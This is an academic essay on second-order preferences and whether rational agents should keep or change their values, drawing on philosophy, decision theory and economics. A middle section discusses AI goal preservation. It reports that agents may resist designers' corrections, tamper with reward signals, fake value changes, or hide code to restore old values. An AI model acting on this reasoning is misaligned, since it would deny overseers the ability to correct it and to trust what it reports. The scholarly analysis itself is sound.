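A second-order preference can deserve less respect than the first-order preference it opposes, even though second-order preferences seem to result from reflection. A heroin addict's wish to be free of his craving does seem to deserve more respect than the craving. But philosophers have also described the reverse case, in which a woman whose friends all use heroin feels an aversion to it and wishes she could lose the aversion, because using heroin would be the easiest way to fit in. Few people would advise her to follow her second-order preference. In both cases, we respect the attitude that opposes heroin, which is second-order only in the addict's case.

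In 2011 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued against the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones. In his example, Kara has a second-order preference for preferring to spend money now over saving it. If she in fact prefers to save, the trumping view implies that she should spend, and it is hard to see why. A defender could say that Kara's second-order preference is only provisional, and that her settled second-order preferences would be more sensible. Bruckner thinks it clearer to distinguish a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about which first-order preference is better. Such a judgement may well have authority, but only because of the reflection behind it. Gary Watson had made a related point against Frankfurt in 1975, arguing that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so they add to the number of competing desires without giving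 any of them special standing.

Bruckner also rejects the milder view that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours. He thinks second-order preferences bear on an action only if the action helps to change or maintain first-order preferences. This seems right in the smoker's case. Suppose nothing he does tonight will affect his craving. If he abstains, he will still prefer smoking, so abstaining will not satisfy his second-order preference to be someone who wants to abstain. He may have other reasons to abstain, such as his health, but they do not depend on his second-order preference.

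Bruckner concludes that second-order preferences belong in the same ordering as everything else the person cares about. This requires some care. If we recorded the smoker's second-order preference simply as a preference for abstaining, he would rank smoking above abstaining and abstaining above smoking, which asymmetry rules out. The solution is to rank fuller descriptions, which include both what he does and what he prefers while doing it. With invented utilities, the smoker's ordering might look like this:

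| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| While preferring to smoke | 5 | 2 |
| While preferring to abstain | 1 | 8 |

All four numbers represent his present preferences, so he can compare them freely. Tonight he can only choose within the upper row, where smoking is better. A course of treatment that changed his preference would move him from the 5 to the 8, so he has good reason to take it, as long as its drawbacks aren't too great. Smoking also tends to keep a craving going. If smoking tonight would make the treatment less likely to work, his second-order preference does give him a reason not to smoke, because the cigarette would help maintain a preference he would rather lose.

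### Whether a rational agent can prefer other preferences

The table is based on the assumption that a rational person can prefer having different preferences to having the ones he has. Alejandro Pérez Carballo denied this in *Noûs* in 2018, arguing that plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If he is right, Jeffrey's description of the smoker cannot be true of anyone minimally rational, and neither can a similar description of the unwilling addict. We would need another explanation of what it is for the addict not to endorse his craving.

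A simple argument for the same conclusion, which need not match his in detail, uses three premises:

1. The agent values having a preference only for the sake of what it would lead her to choose.
2. Whatever preference she had, she would act on it.
3. She judges those choices by the preferences she has now.

It follows that

value of having a preference = current utility of the option that this preference would make her choose

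Her current preferences make her choose the option with the highest current utility. No other preferences can make her choose anything better by that standard, so none can be worth more to her than the ones she has. Some may be worth just as much, if they would lead to the same choice. (The argument that agents will protect their goals from change relies on similar reasoning.)

Suppose the addict assigns a utility of 5 to taking the drug and 2 to abstaining. He will do whichever he prefers, so a preference for the drug is worth 5 to him and a preference for abstaining only 2. By this reasoning he should be glad of his addiction, which is absurd if he hates it. Either at least one premise is false of him, or he is irrational.

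The third premise is hard to reject, because the addict has no other preferences to judge by at the moment. The second is more doubtful in general, since people often fail to do what they prefer, but the addict does act on his craving. The first premise, that he values preferences only for the choices they lead to, seems false of him. The 2 was his utility for abstaining while craving the drug. Without the craving, he would abstain contentedly, and he may rank that well above taking the drug. The smoker's table has the same structure, with an 8 for abstaining when he wants to abstain.

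One could object that this only shows that withdrawal is unpleasant. If the addict wants to lose his craving because abstaining would then hurt less, he is like someone who wants a headache to stop, and is not really rejecting his preference for the drug. Many wishes to be free of an addiction are partly of this kind. But even if withdrawal were painless and the drug harmless, the addict might still hate being a person who wants heroin more than anything else. Preferences are facts about the world, and people can care about them for their own sake, as they care about being honest or brave. An argument that excludes such attitudes from the start cannot show that they are irrational. At most, it shows that an agent who cares about her preferences only as guides to choice has no reason to want different ones.

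Even if people can have second-order preferences against their own preferences, this may not be the best explanation of every unwilling addict. Some addicts may prefer, all things considered, to abstain, but have a craving so strong that they act against that preference. They have no need to wish for a different preference, since they already have the one they want. Others may prefer the drug but judge that taking it is bad, much as the man with the Porsche has a judgement that conflicts with his desires. The right description probably varies from one addict to another, and their behaviour will often not show which one fits, because addicts of either sort may take the drug whenever they can get it.

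### Giang and the utility of a utility function

Pettigrew considers Giang, whose second-order preference is milder than the addict's. Giang values seriousness in books, films, careers and conversation, and does not value frivolity at all. He has a dry wit and could join in when his friends are joking, and even enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that his values will move towards hers if he spends more time with her.

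Giang does not want to reverse his preferences, only to change their strength. Suppose that he compares an evening of serious discussion, an evening of jokes and a mixture of the two:

| | Serious evening | Mixed evening | Evening of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giang's values now | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Values more like Gail's | 10 | 7 | 0 |

He ranks the evenings in the same order in both rows, so a preference about which ranking to have would not capture the change he hopes for. What would change is which gambles he accepts. At present, a mixed evening is exactly as good for him as a 40% chance of a serious one and a 60% chance of nothing but jokes. With values more like Gail's, he would insist on a 70% chance of the serious evening before giving up the mixed one. He therefore has to rank utility functions to express what he wants.

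The proposal that Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution gives each utility function a utility of its own. He finds something close to it in the work of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, and illustrates it with a decision about adopting a child. Someone might prefer to remain childless but also prefer to be a person who would rather adopt. Under the proposal, that person should adopt if doing so would give them the values they would like to have.

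Pettigrew mentions two ways to make this precise. One is to choose whatever leads to the utility function with the highest second-order utility. Giang should then spend his evenings with Gail even if he would find every one of them unbearable, because his first-order utilities play no part in the decision. The other is to add up the first-order utilities an option would have under each set of values, after multiplying each by the second-order utility of having those values. Pettigrew thinks this may be the better version, but it has a mathematical problem. Suppose that the person considering adoption has these utilities, and that the two sets of first-order utilities are already on a common scale:

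| | Adopt | Remain childless | Second-order utility of having these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that favour staying childless | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Values that favour adopting | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Adopting scores 1 × 2 + 3 × 7 = 23 and remaining childless scores 1 × 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, so he should adopt. But adding 10 to both second-order utilities, which changes only their arbitrary zero point, makes the weights 11 and 13. Adopting then scores 113 and remaining childless scores 118, so he should remain childless. The rule would need weights with a meaningful zero, and preferences between sets of values do not determine one.

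Pettigrew's own objections are more general. Second-order utilities often change together with first-order ones. Aneri may now be glad that she values self-direction, and after police training she may be just as glad that she values conformity. Her second-order preferences then conflict just as her first-order ones do, and she has to decide which to follow. Each self may also prefer the other's preferences. A childless person may wish he wanted children, and once he is a parent he may want his children but wish he had kept his old preference for a life without them. Appealing to third-order preferences might start an infinite regress, and in practice people soon stop having higher-order preferences. Pettigrew can make sense of someone who wishes he preferred Handel to *The X Factor* and also dislikes himself for the snobbery of that wish, but he finds anything above this third level far-fetched.

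He also denies that second-order utilities should have priority when they conflict with first-order ones. He treats the conflict as a kind of incoherence, like believing that the temperature is below 15°C while disbelieving that it is below 30°C. A person can repair that by changing either attitude. Likewise, Giang could learn to value frivolity, but he could also stop wishing that he valued it. Reflection might improve Giang's values if they were irrational, for instance because his preferences were circular. But Pettigrew asks whether the old values or the new ones would be the standard for improvement if the old ones were already rational.

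The comparison with temperature is not quite right, because being below 15°C entails being below 30°C, whereas Giang's ranking of evenings does not entail that he should be pleased to have it. He could keep both attitudes for the rest of his life without contradicting himself. But Pettigrew's objection to giving second-order utilities priority does not depend on the comparison, and it agrees with what Bruckner found in Kara's case. Giang's wish to be more like Gail gives him a reason to see her more often, since doing so would change his values, but he still has to weigh that reason against the evenings he would, for now, regard as wasted.

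## When a rational agent should keep or change its values

Giang would welcome a change in his values. But a well-known argument implies that rational agents usually have a reason to resist such changes, whatever their values are. It starts from the fact that much of what people care about depends on what their later selves will do. If Fernando signs nothing, for example, his retired self, who will care more about his children than about charities, will decide where his pension goes.

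### The argument for keeping one's values

Suppose that an agent has the utility function U now, and that its later self will choose from some menu, which is a set of options. A later self that still has U will pick the option that scores highest by U. A later self with a different function, V, will pick whatever scores highest by V. That may turn out to be the same option. If it is a different one, it cannot be better by U, because nothing on the menu beats the option that scores highest by U. So

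U(what a self with U would pick) ≥ U(what a self with V would pick)

The same holds for expected utility under uncertainty, as long as both selves would have the same information. The agent never gains, by its present standard, from leaving the choice to a self with V, and it loses if there is any chance of a menu on which V favours an option that U ranks lower. Suppose Fernando now assigns a utility of 10 to the charities getting the money and 4 to his children getting it. Then retiring with his present values is worth 10 to him, and retiring with the values he expects to have is worth only 4. He would do well to take a pill that kept his present values from changing, if one existed and had no side effects.

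The usual illustration of why a rational agent would keep its values comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that if he wanted to kill people, he would probably do it. He might be perfectly content after taking the pill, but that gives him no reason to take it, because his contentment wouldn't keep anyone alive.

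This reasoning resembles the argument that minimally rational agents must prefer the preferences they actually have. But it can support a weaker conclusion, that an agent has a reason to keep its values which other reasons may outweigh.

### From a design rule to a prediction

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the principle part of a design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It carries out a rewrite only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, its code and its environment, that

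utility of making the change now > utility of leaving the code alone and searching on

Both sides of the comparison use the utility function that the machine has before the change. The machine may rewrite that function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that assigns enormous rewards. The comparison also includes all later rewrites that the new code would make, since they affect how useful the switch is. In a variant with "≥" in place of ">", the machine makes any change that it can prove is no worse according to the old function, so its values could drift within that limit.

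Steve Omohundro applied the principle to AI systems in general. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, whatever design they start from. In a talk about the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from an arsonist and ends up with the goal of burning books. Such a change would make the agent work against what it used to care about, so an agent that can foresee it has a reason to protect its utility function.

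Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that rational agents will try to preserve their utility functions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored function equals zero. The agent can best satisfy such a function by replacing it. Second, an agent might delete part of its function to save storage space if it never expects to need that part. Omohundro thought neither case likely. In the third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm its other goals, and shows the changed function to a potential attacker, who then leaves it alone.

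### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent acts and then observes something at each step. Each action also sets the utility function that the agent will have at the next step, so it can change its values whenever it likes. Utilities at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The three kinds differ in how they evaluate the future:

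- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current function, but predicts its own actions as if changing itself could not affect them.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current function and correctly predicts that a changed self will act on changed values.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface allows it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, whatever happens on the board. To see how the three kinds differ, suppose that playing well brings an average utility of 0.5 per step by the original function, and that a player who doesn't care about winning averages 0.1. If γ is 0.9, a steady utility of x per step adds up to x + 0.9x +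 0.81x + ... = 10x. The agents then score the two options as follows:

| Agent | Keeping the chess function | Switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the new utility function because doing so gives it a total of 10, the highest any future could have. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its easy utility, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it is indifferent and might change itself by accident or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would play badly if it switched, so it keeps its current utility function.

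Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a realistic agent starts by choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its own computation. Bill Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy for such an agent involves no self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

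The realistic agent is safe only by the standard of its original function. If its designers gave it the wrong function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also find other ways to cheat. The chess system's function rewards a signal that reports wins, and the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chess program that sends the signal. Omohundro's remedy is to define the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world rather than a number stored in the machine.

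The hedonistic agent follows the same rule that made police work seem slightly better for Aneri. She had no common scale for her two sets of values, but here the limits of 0 and 1 provide one. The theorem about hedonistic agents implies that if Aneri had such a scale, followed the rule and could choose her values freely, she would choose whichever values were easiest to satisfy, rather than the police officer's or the conservation officer's. This is an extreme version of Pettigrew's complaint that such a person would accept any change that left her better satisfied.

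The argument for keeping one's values therefore holds only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a changed self would act. The function must also not reward the change itself, unlike Omohundro's self-referring function and Giang's second-order preference. Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that utilities not depend on self-modifications. They also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. They call this assumption mainly technical, but it fails whenever others can see the change and respond to it.

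### The timing problem

Some philosophers reject the argument even where all its assumptions hold. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent is means-irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means the goal requires. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent who abandons a goal is never irrational in this way, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

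This fits a popular view of what instrumental rationality requires. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, discusses the worry that, if people have reason to take the means to whatever they intend, they can acquire reasons just by forming an intention. A poisoner would then have a reason to buy poison. On the wide-scope view, rationality only forbids intending an end while not taking the necessary means. The poisoner can comply by either buying poison or giving up the murder. If giving up an end is always a permissible way to comply, it is hard to see how doing so could be instrumentally irrational. The usual examples of such requirements also concern attitudes held at the same time. Ferrero (2012) points out in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that it is less clear whether rationality constrains how attitudes at different times fit together.

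The most detailed replies so far have come from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, rather than from journals. One critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. According to the critic, Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do something necessary to get one.

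Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the means to one's goal, no matter when the failure occurs.

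The critic seems to be right, and Fernando's case helps to show why. If he could sign his charity agreement without giving anything up and didn't bother, he would be making an ordinary mistake about means, even though the charities would lose the money only after he had stopped minding. Someone who wants to leave her house to a friend but never writes a will makes the same mistake, although she will be dead and have no goals when her plan fails. If the timing of the failure excused Marian, it would excuse both of them too.

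Marian could still drop her goal on the spot, so that she never has the goal while neglecting the means. A different reply is stronger here: dropping the goal is itself a choice, and she still has the goal while she makes it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion compares two agents that make paperclips. Each can choose between two actions that produce ten paperclips now, but one of the actions also makes the agent want to bake cakes instead. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either action, while an agent that cares about all the paperclips it will ever make has a clear reason to avoid the one that changes its goal. The second agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

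Southan replied that an agent can evaluate the future by its current goal and still regard failure as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal. In the example discussed, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers her some. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. On Southan's view, she has failed by the standard of her old goal, but not at any goal she now has. Southan conceded that cake is not the best example.

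It may be a good example of a desire that is conditional on its own persistence, though. Parfit observed that people want some things only if they will still want them when the time comes. Most desires for cake are like this, as is Pettigrew's desire for lemon sorbet. Gandhi's desire that people not die is different, since he wants them to live whether or not he will still care. Even if Ronya's desire is conditional, she need not be indifferent to dropping it. If she cares about how many slices she eats while wanting cake, dropping the goal leaves her with one fewer. If she cares only about never going without cake while wanting it, she has a reason to drop the goal as soon as there is any risk of that. She would be indifferent only if she cared about nothing but avoiding such failures and was certain to avoid them whether or not she kept the goal.

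Another participant doubted that something an agent can drop without any sense of loss is a goal, since goals normally motivate as desires do. Southan agreed that a challenge to the argument should focus on what it means to have a goal. If goals can be just targets that an agent pursues for as long as it has them, Southan and colleagues are right that means-rationality does not require the agent to keep them. But a preference ranks outcomes, including ones that occur after the agent has lost the preference. An agent that ranks whole futures and prefers those in which it keeps its values would be choosing an option it ranks lower if it abandoned them.

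Southan and colleagues accept that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is often rational. They claim only that abandoning the goal is not irrational. Neither claim implies that agents will in fact keep or abandon their goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) similarly distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A person may likewise see that becoming a parent will weaken her devotion to chess, regard this as a loss, and have the child anyway.

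People may also keep their goals for quite different reasons. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that stable goals save mental effort, protect a project from interference and keep people motivated when no reward is in sight. These benefits come from not reconsidering too often, so they would favour keeping a newly acquired goal just as much as an old one.

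### Types that others can see

The inequality at the start of the argument compares two later selves choosing from the same menu of options. But when other people respond to an agent's type, different later selves may face different menus, and the agent may then satisfy its current values better by changing them.

The ultimatum game is a simple example. A proposer suggests how to divide 10 units of money between himself and a responder, in whole units. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose that the proposer cares only about his own money and can see what type of responder he faces:

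| Offer to responder | Proposer's gain if she accepts anything | Proposer's gain if she rejects offers below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The proposer offers 1 to the responder who accepts anything and 4 to the one who rejects low offers. Suppose a responder cares only about money and can change her type before the proposer makes his offer. She will receive 1 if she stays as she is, and 4 if she comes to hate low offers so much that she would rather get nothing than accept one. By her current values she should change, because 4 is better than 1.

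She can't get the same result by keeping her values and planning to turn down low offers. Once she is offered 1, accepting gives her 1 and rejecting gives her 0, so with her current values she would accept, and a proposer who can see those values knows this. With the new values, she would prefer to reject the offer, so if all goes well the proposer won't make it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss many cases of this kind for artificial agents. An agent might do better by its current utility function if it behaved as another function recommends. They first ask why it wouldn't then just behave that way and keep its current function. They answer that changing the function can itself be part of the best behaviour. In the simplest case, somebody threatens to destroy everything the agent values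 unless it changes its utility function, and has a brain scanner that would reveal any pretence. They conclude that a rational agent should change its function if and only if it expects the change to be an improvement by its current function. This is Schmidhuber's rule again, except that here the improvement usually comes from how others will respond.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose an agent would gain if Alice treated it well, and it offers her a reward for doing so. Once Alice has done her part, giving her the reward only makes the agent worse off, so she has no reason to trust an agent that cares only about its own gains. But if she can see that the agent has come to hate breaking its word, she can trust it. This time the agent does have to follow through, but by its old values Alice's help is still worth the reward.

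### Drugs, dispositions and natural selection

Parfit used a more violent example, based on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are on their way but won't arrive in time. Giving up the gold won't protect the family either, because the robber may kill them so they can't identify him. The man drinks a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and therefore asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

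The man's current values, above all his love for his children, support taking the drug but not what he says after taking it. Parfit concluded that a rational person can have good reason to acquire an irrational disposition, but that acting on it is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Both can agree that the man should take the drug, so they don't need to settle this dispute to decide whether he should change type. The dispute also doesn't arise in the ultimatum game if the responder changes her values, because someone who really would rather have nothing than an insulting offer is not irrational when she turns one down.

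In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier applied his view to the prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always confesses, which in this context counts as defecting, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. Gauthier didn't assume that people can read each other's dispositions perfectly. It is enough if they do so well enough, and a calculation modelled on his shows how well. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 4 while the victim gets 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of her own kind and gets exploited. The average gains are

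constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3rq

When half the population are constrained maximisers, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, a constrained maximiser averages 1.75 and a straightforward maximiser 1.15. A person who cares only about her own gains then has a selfish reason to become less single-minded about them. If people can only guess at each other's dispositions, so that p and q are both 0.5, the averages are 1.25 and 1.75, and she should stay as she is.

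Such a type can become common without anyone choosing it. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed treating preferences as a product of evolution. In their approach, preferences determine how individuals act, but only the material results of those actions determine how many descendants they have. Individuals who resent unfair treatment can then do better than individuals who care only about material gain, because others recognise the resentment and treat them more fairly. In the ultimatum game above, responders who hate low offers would collect 4 units each time, while the others would collect 1. Later models by other economists confirmed that this advantage generally disappears when opponents cannot observe preferences at all.

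Natural selection favors types that leave more descendants, while a person deciding whether to change judges the options by her current values. Güth and Yaari's result may therefore help explain why people resent unfairness, but it doesn't show that someone who lacks this resentment should want it. That depends on whether having it would further the things she now cares about.

### Paying to become a one-boxer

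An agent can also have reason to change how it chooses, even if what it wants stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. The choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

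Suppose, however, that she learns about the problem before the predictor has examined her, and can make herself into someone who takes only one box. The predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent. Her expected winnings are

as a one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

as a two-boxer: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Her choice of type now affects what the predictor will find, and so what goes into the closed box. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the change. If she values each dollar equally, she should be willing to pay almost $979,000 for it. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she should pay nothing, because becoming a one-boxer then would only lose her the $1,000.

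The responder in the ultimatum game hopes never to turn down an offer, but a successful one-boxer always leaves behind $1,000 that a causal decision theorist would have taken. Some philosophers think it embarrassing for causal decision theory that following it can require becoming someone who disobeys it. Defenders such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper reply that a predictor who rewards irrationality is bound to make irrational people rich. On either view, an agent who follows causal decision theory before the prediction has good reason to become a one-boxer.

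### Visibility, faking and durability

In all these cases, the agent gains only if others believe it has its new type. How confident they must be depends on the stakes. In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer thinks the responder will reject offers below 4 with probability q. Offering 4 gives him 6 for certain, while offering 1 gives him 9(1 − q) on average, so he does better to offer 4 if q is above one third. The responder also faces a risk. Suppose the proposer will notice her new type with probability v, and will otherwise offer 1, which she will reject. The change then brings her 4v on average, compared with the 1 she would get without it. By her old values, it is worth making only if v is above one quarter.

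If every responder claims to reject low offers, the proposer learns nothing from the claim and has to go by how common the real type is. If fewer than a third are genuine, he offers everyone 1, which the pretenders accept, while the genuine ones reject it and get nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would usually do best by keeping its values and convincing others that it had changed them, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An artificial agent might show them its code, or let a trusted program read the code and report only the utility function. People can't do this, but the economist Robert Frank has argued that blushing and other involuntary signs of emotion partly serve the same purpose.

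An agent can be worse off if others know it cannot lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. An agent known to be incapable of lying will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak castle. If an agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, this agent loses 5 on average, while one that everyone knows might lie loses only 2. Judged by its current values, the
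 second agent should therefore avoid becoming visibly honest.

The new type also has to last until the others' response no longer depends on it. If the responder's hatred of low offers will wear off before she has to answer, a proposer who knows this will offer her 1. A predictor who foresees that a one-boxer will go back to two-boxing before choosing will leave the closed box empty. Parfit's drug needs to work only until the robber has gone, and the man would not want it to last longer. An agent that changes type for strategic reasons would often like to change back afterwards. Miller and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent might hide a virus near its code to restore its old utility function later. But fear of such hidden mechanisms makes others less willing to trust any change.

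The argument for keeping one's values also applies after they change, because the new self judges the future by its new values and so has a reason to protect them. Miller and colleagues expect that such an agent would search its own code for anything its earlier self had planted there. This motive makes a change of values more durable than a resolution, but also harder to undo if it turns out badly.

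Two agents can both end up worse off if each adopts values that make them a tougher bargainer. If two people have to agree on how to split $100 to get any of it, and each has come to find anything less than $80 unbearable, they will get nothing. Their old values would endorse the change only if there were a good enough chance of meeting someone more flexible.

A series of changes can also leave an agent with values that its first self would never have agreed to adopt. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him just 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money, so he might accept. But the slightly altered Gandhi would then decide whether to take the next pill, and after enough pills he could be a killer. Miller and colleagues tell a similar story about an AI system that wants only paperclips and agrees to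 care equally about thumbtacks to win an ally. Later, a powerful newcomer that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless both allies adopt its values. By their new, mixed values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree.

The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by adding a condition to its first change that it would never accept a further change that was worse by its original function. But its ally would then have to trust an agent whose old values could still override its new ones.

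## What choices reveal about preferences over future selves

Pettigrew decides what Aneri and Fernando prefer, but an observer has to find out what real people prefer. Economists have traditionally preferred to do this by watching what people do rather than by asking them. Someone who pays to change or restrain a later self seems to reveal a preference about that self, but how much an observer can infer depends on what else could explain the payment.

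### A choice and its date

On the revealed-preference view, a person who takes one option when she could have had another shows that she ranks the first at least as high as the second. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference tests whether such choices are consistent. Ignoring ties, it requires that if she takes x when y is available, she never takes y when x is available. Suppose Aneri can have either the conservation job or the police place, and takes the conservation job. If she is offered the same two options again and takes the police place, she violates the axiom, because no single ranking can put each option above the other.

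Now suppose the conservation job falls through, so Aneri trains for the police after all, and ten years later she turns down a conservation post to stay in the force. Her choices at 25 and 35 together violate the axiom, but she may have been rational at both ages. An observer could treat her younger and older selves as separate choosers, each with a consistent ranking. But then any record of choices would pass the test, because the observer can always assign an inconsistent choice to a new self. *Conflicted Individuals* (Ferreira, 2017) proposes a framework that records when people make their choices, and applies it to changing preferences, learning by trial and error, and inertia. Any of these might explain why Aneri stays.

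Even a dated choice shows only how the chooser ranked her options at the time. Aneri's choice at 25 reveals what her current values favour, and her choice at 35 reveals what the officer's values favour, but neither shows which of the two selves she would rather be. Nobody can offer her a direct choice between them either. An employer can offer her a job that may change her values, but she cannot choose to be the officer of 45 without first spending twenty years becoming her, and she can never choose to be somebody else altogether.

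Greaves and Lederman reply that a preference need not be a disposition to choose, as Arrow's incurable patient shows. But that doesn't help an observer discover extended preferences that no choice expresses. An observer can, however, see people do things that change or bind their later selves, such as joining the police, signing Fernando's agreement or putting savings out of reach.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed choosers

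Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods will stick to it when he is free to reconsider. The answer depends on how he discounts the future. Suppose that in 1956 he can plan to have either a treat worth 10 in 1957 or one worth 13 in 1958. He gives full weight to the present, a weight of 0.6 to anything a year away and 0.5 to anything two years away. In 1956 the treats are worth

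0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.5 × 13 = 6.5

so he plans to wait. By 1957 the smaller treat has become immediate and the larger one is a year off, so they are worth 10 and 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, and he abandons the plan. If each year of delay had multiplied the value by 0.8, he would have preferred to wait in both years. Strotz proved that plans are generally safe from revision only when people discount at a constant rate like this.

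The man has learned nothing new in 1957 and enjoys treats as much as ever, but Strotz described him as "a different person with a new discount function". If he doesn't foresee the change, he will keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. If he does foresee it, he can bind his later self, as people do when they join a savings club that pays poor interest. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Alternatively, the man can choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Later economists call the spendthrift naive and the man who plans around his later self sophisticated.

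In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the difference with a potential drug addict, whose rankings might look like this:

| | Ranking now | Ranking after trying the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Try the drug, then stop | 1st | 2nd |
| Never try it | 2nd | no longer possible |
| Try the drug and carry on | 3rd | 1st |

A naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, but becomes addicted, which is the outcome she now ranks last. A sophisticated chooser never tries it. Someone who can commit herself, perhaps by arranging for a friend to lock her in afterwards, tries it once and stops, which is the outcome she ranks first. All three have the same current values and expect or face the same change, but an observer sees one become addicted, one abstain, and one arrange to stop after a single use.

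The sophisticated chooser can also appear to break the weak axiom. If she could only ever buy one dose, she would try the drug. When more doses are available she abstains, even though trying it once still seems to be an option. The inconsistency disappears if the observer excludes the options she could not get herself to carry out, but to identify those, the observer must already know what her later self would choose.

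A naive person and a sophisticated one sometimes behave the same way. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that with logarithmic utility the two save the same amounts. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies people whose tastes change but who never revise their plans, and derives revealed-preference tests for them. So keeping to a plan is weak evidence that a person's values have stayed the same.

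### Keeping options open

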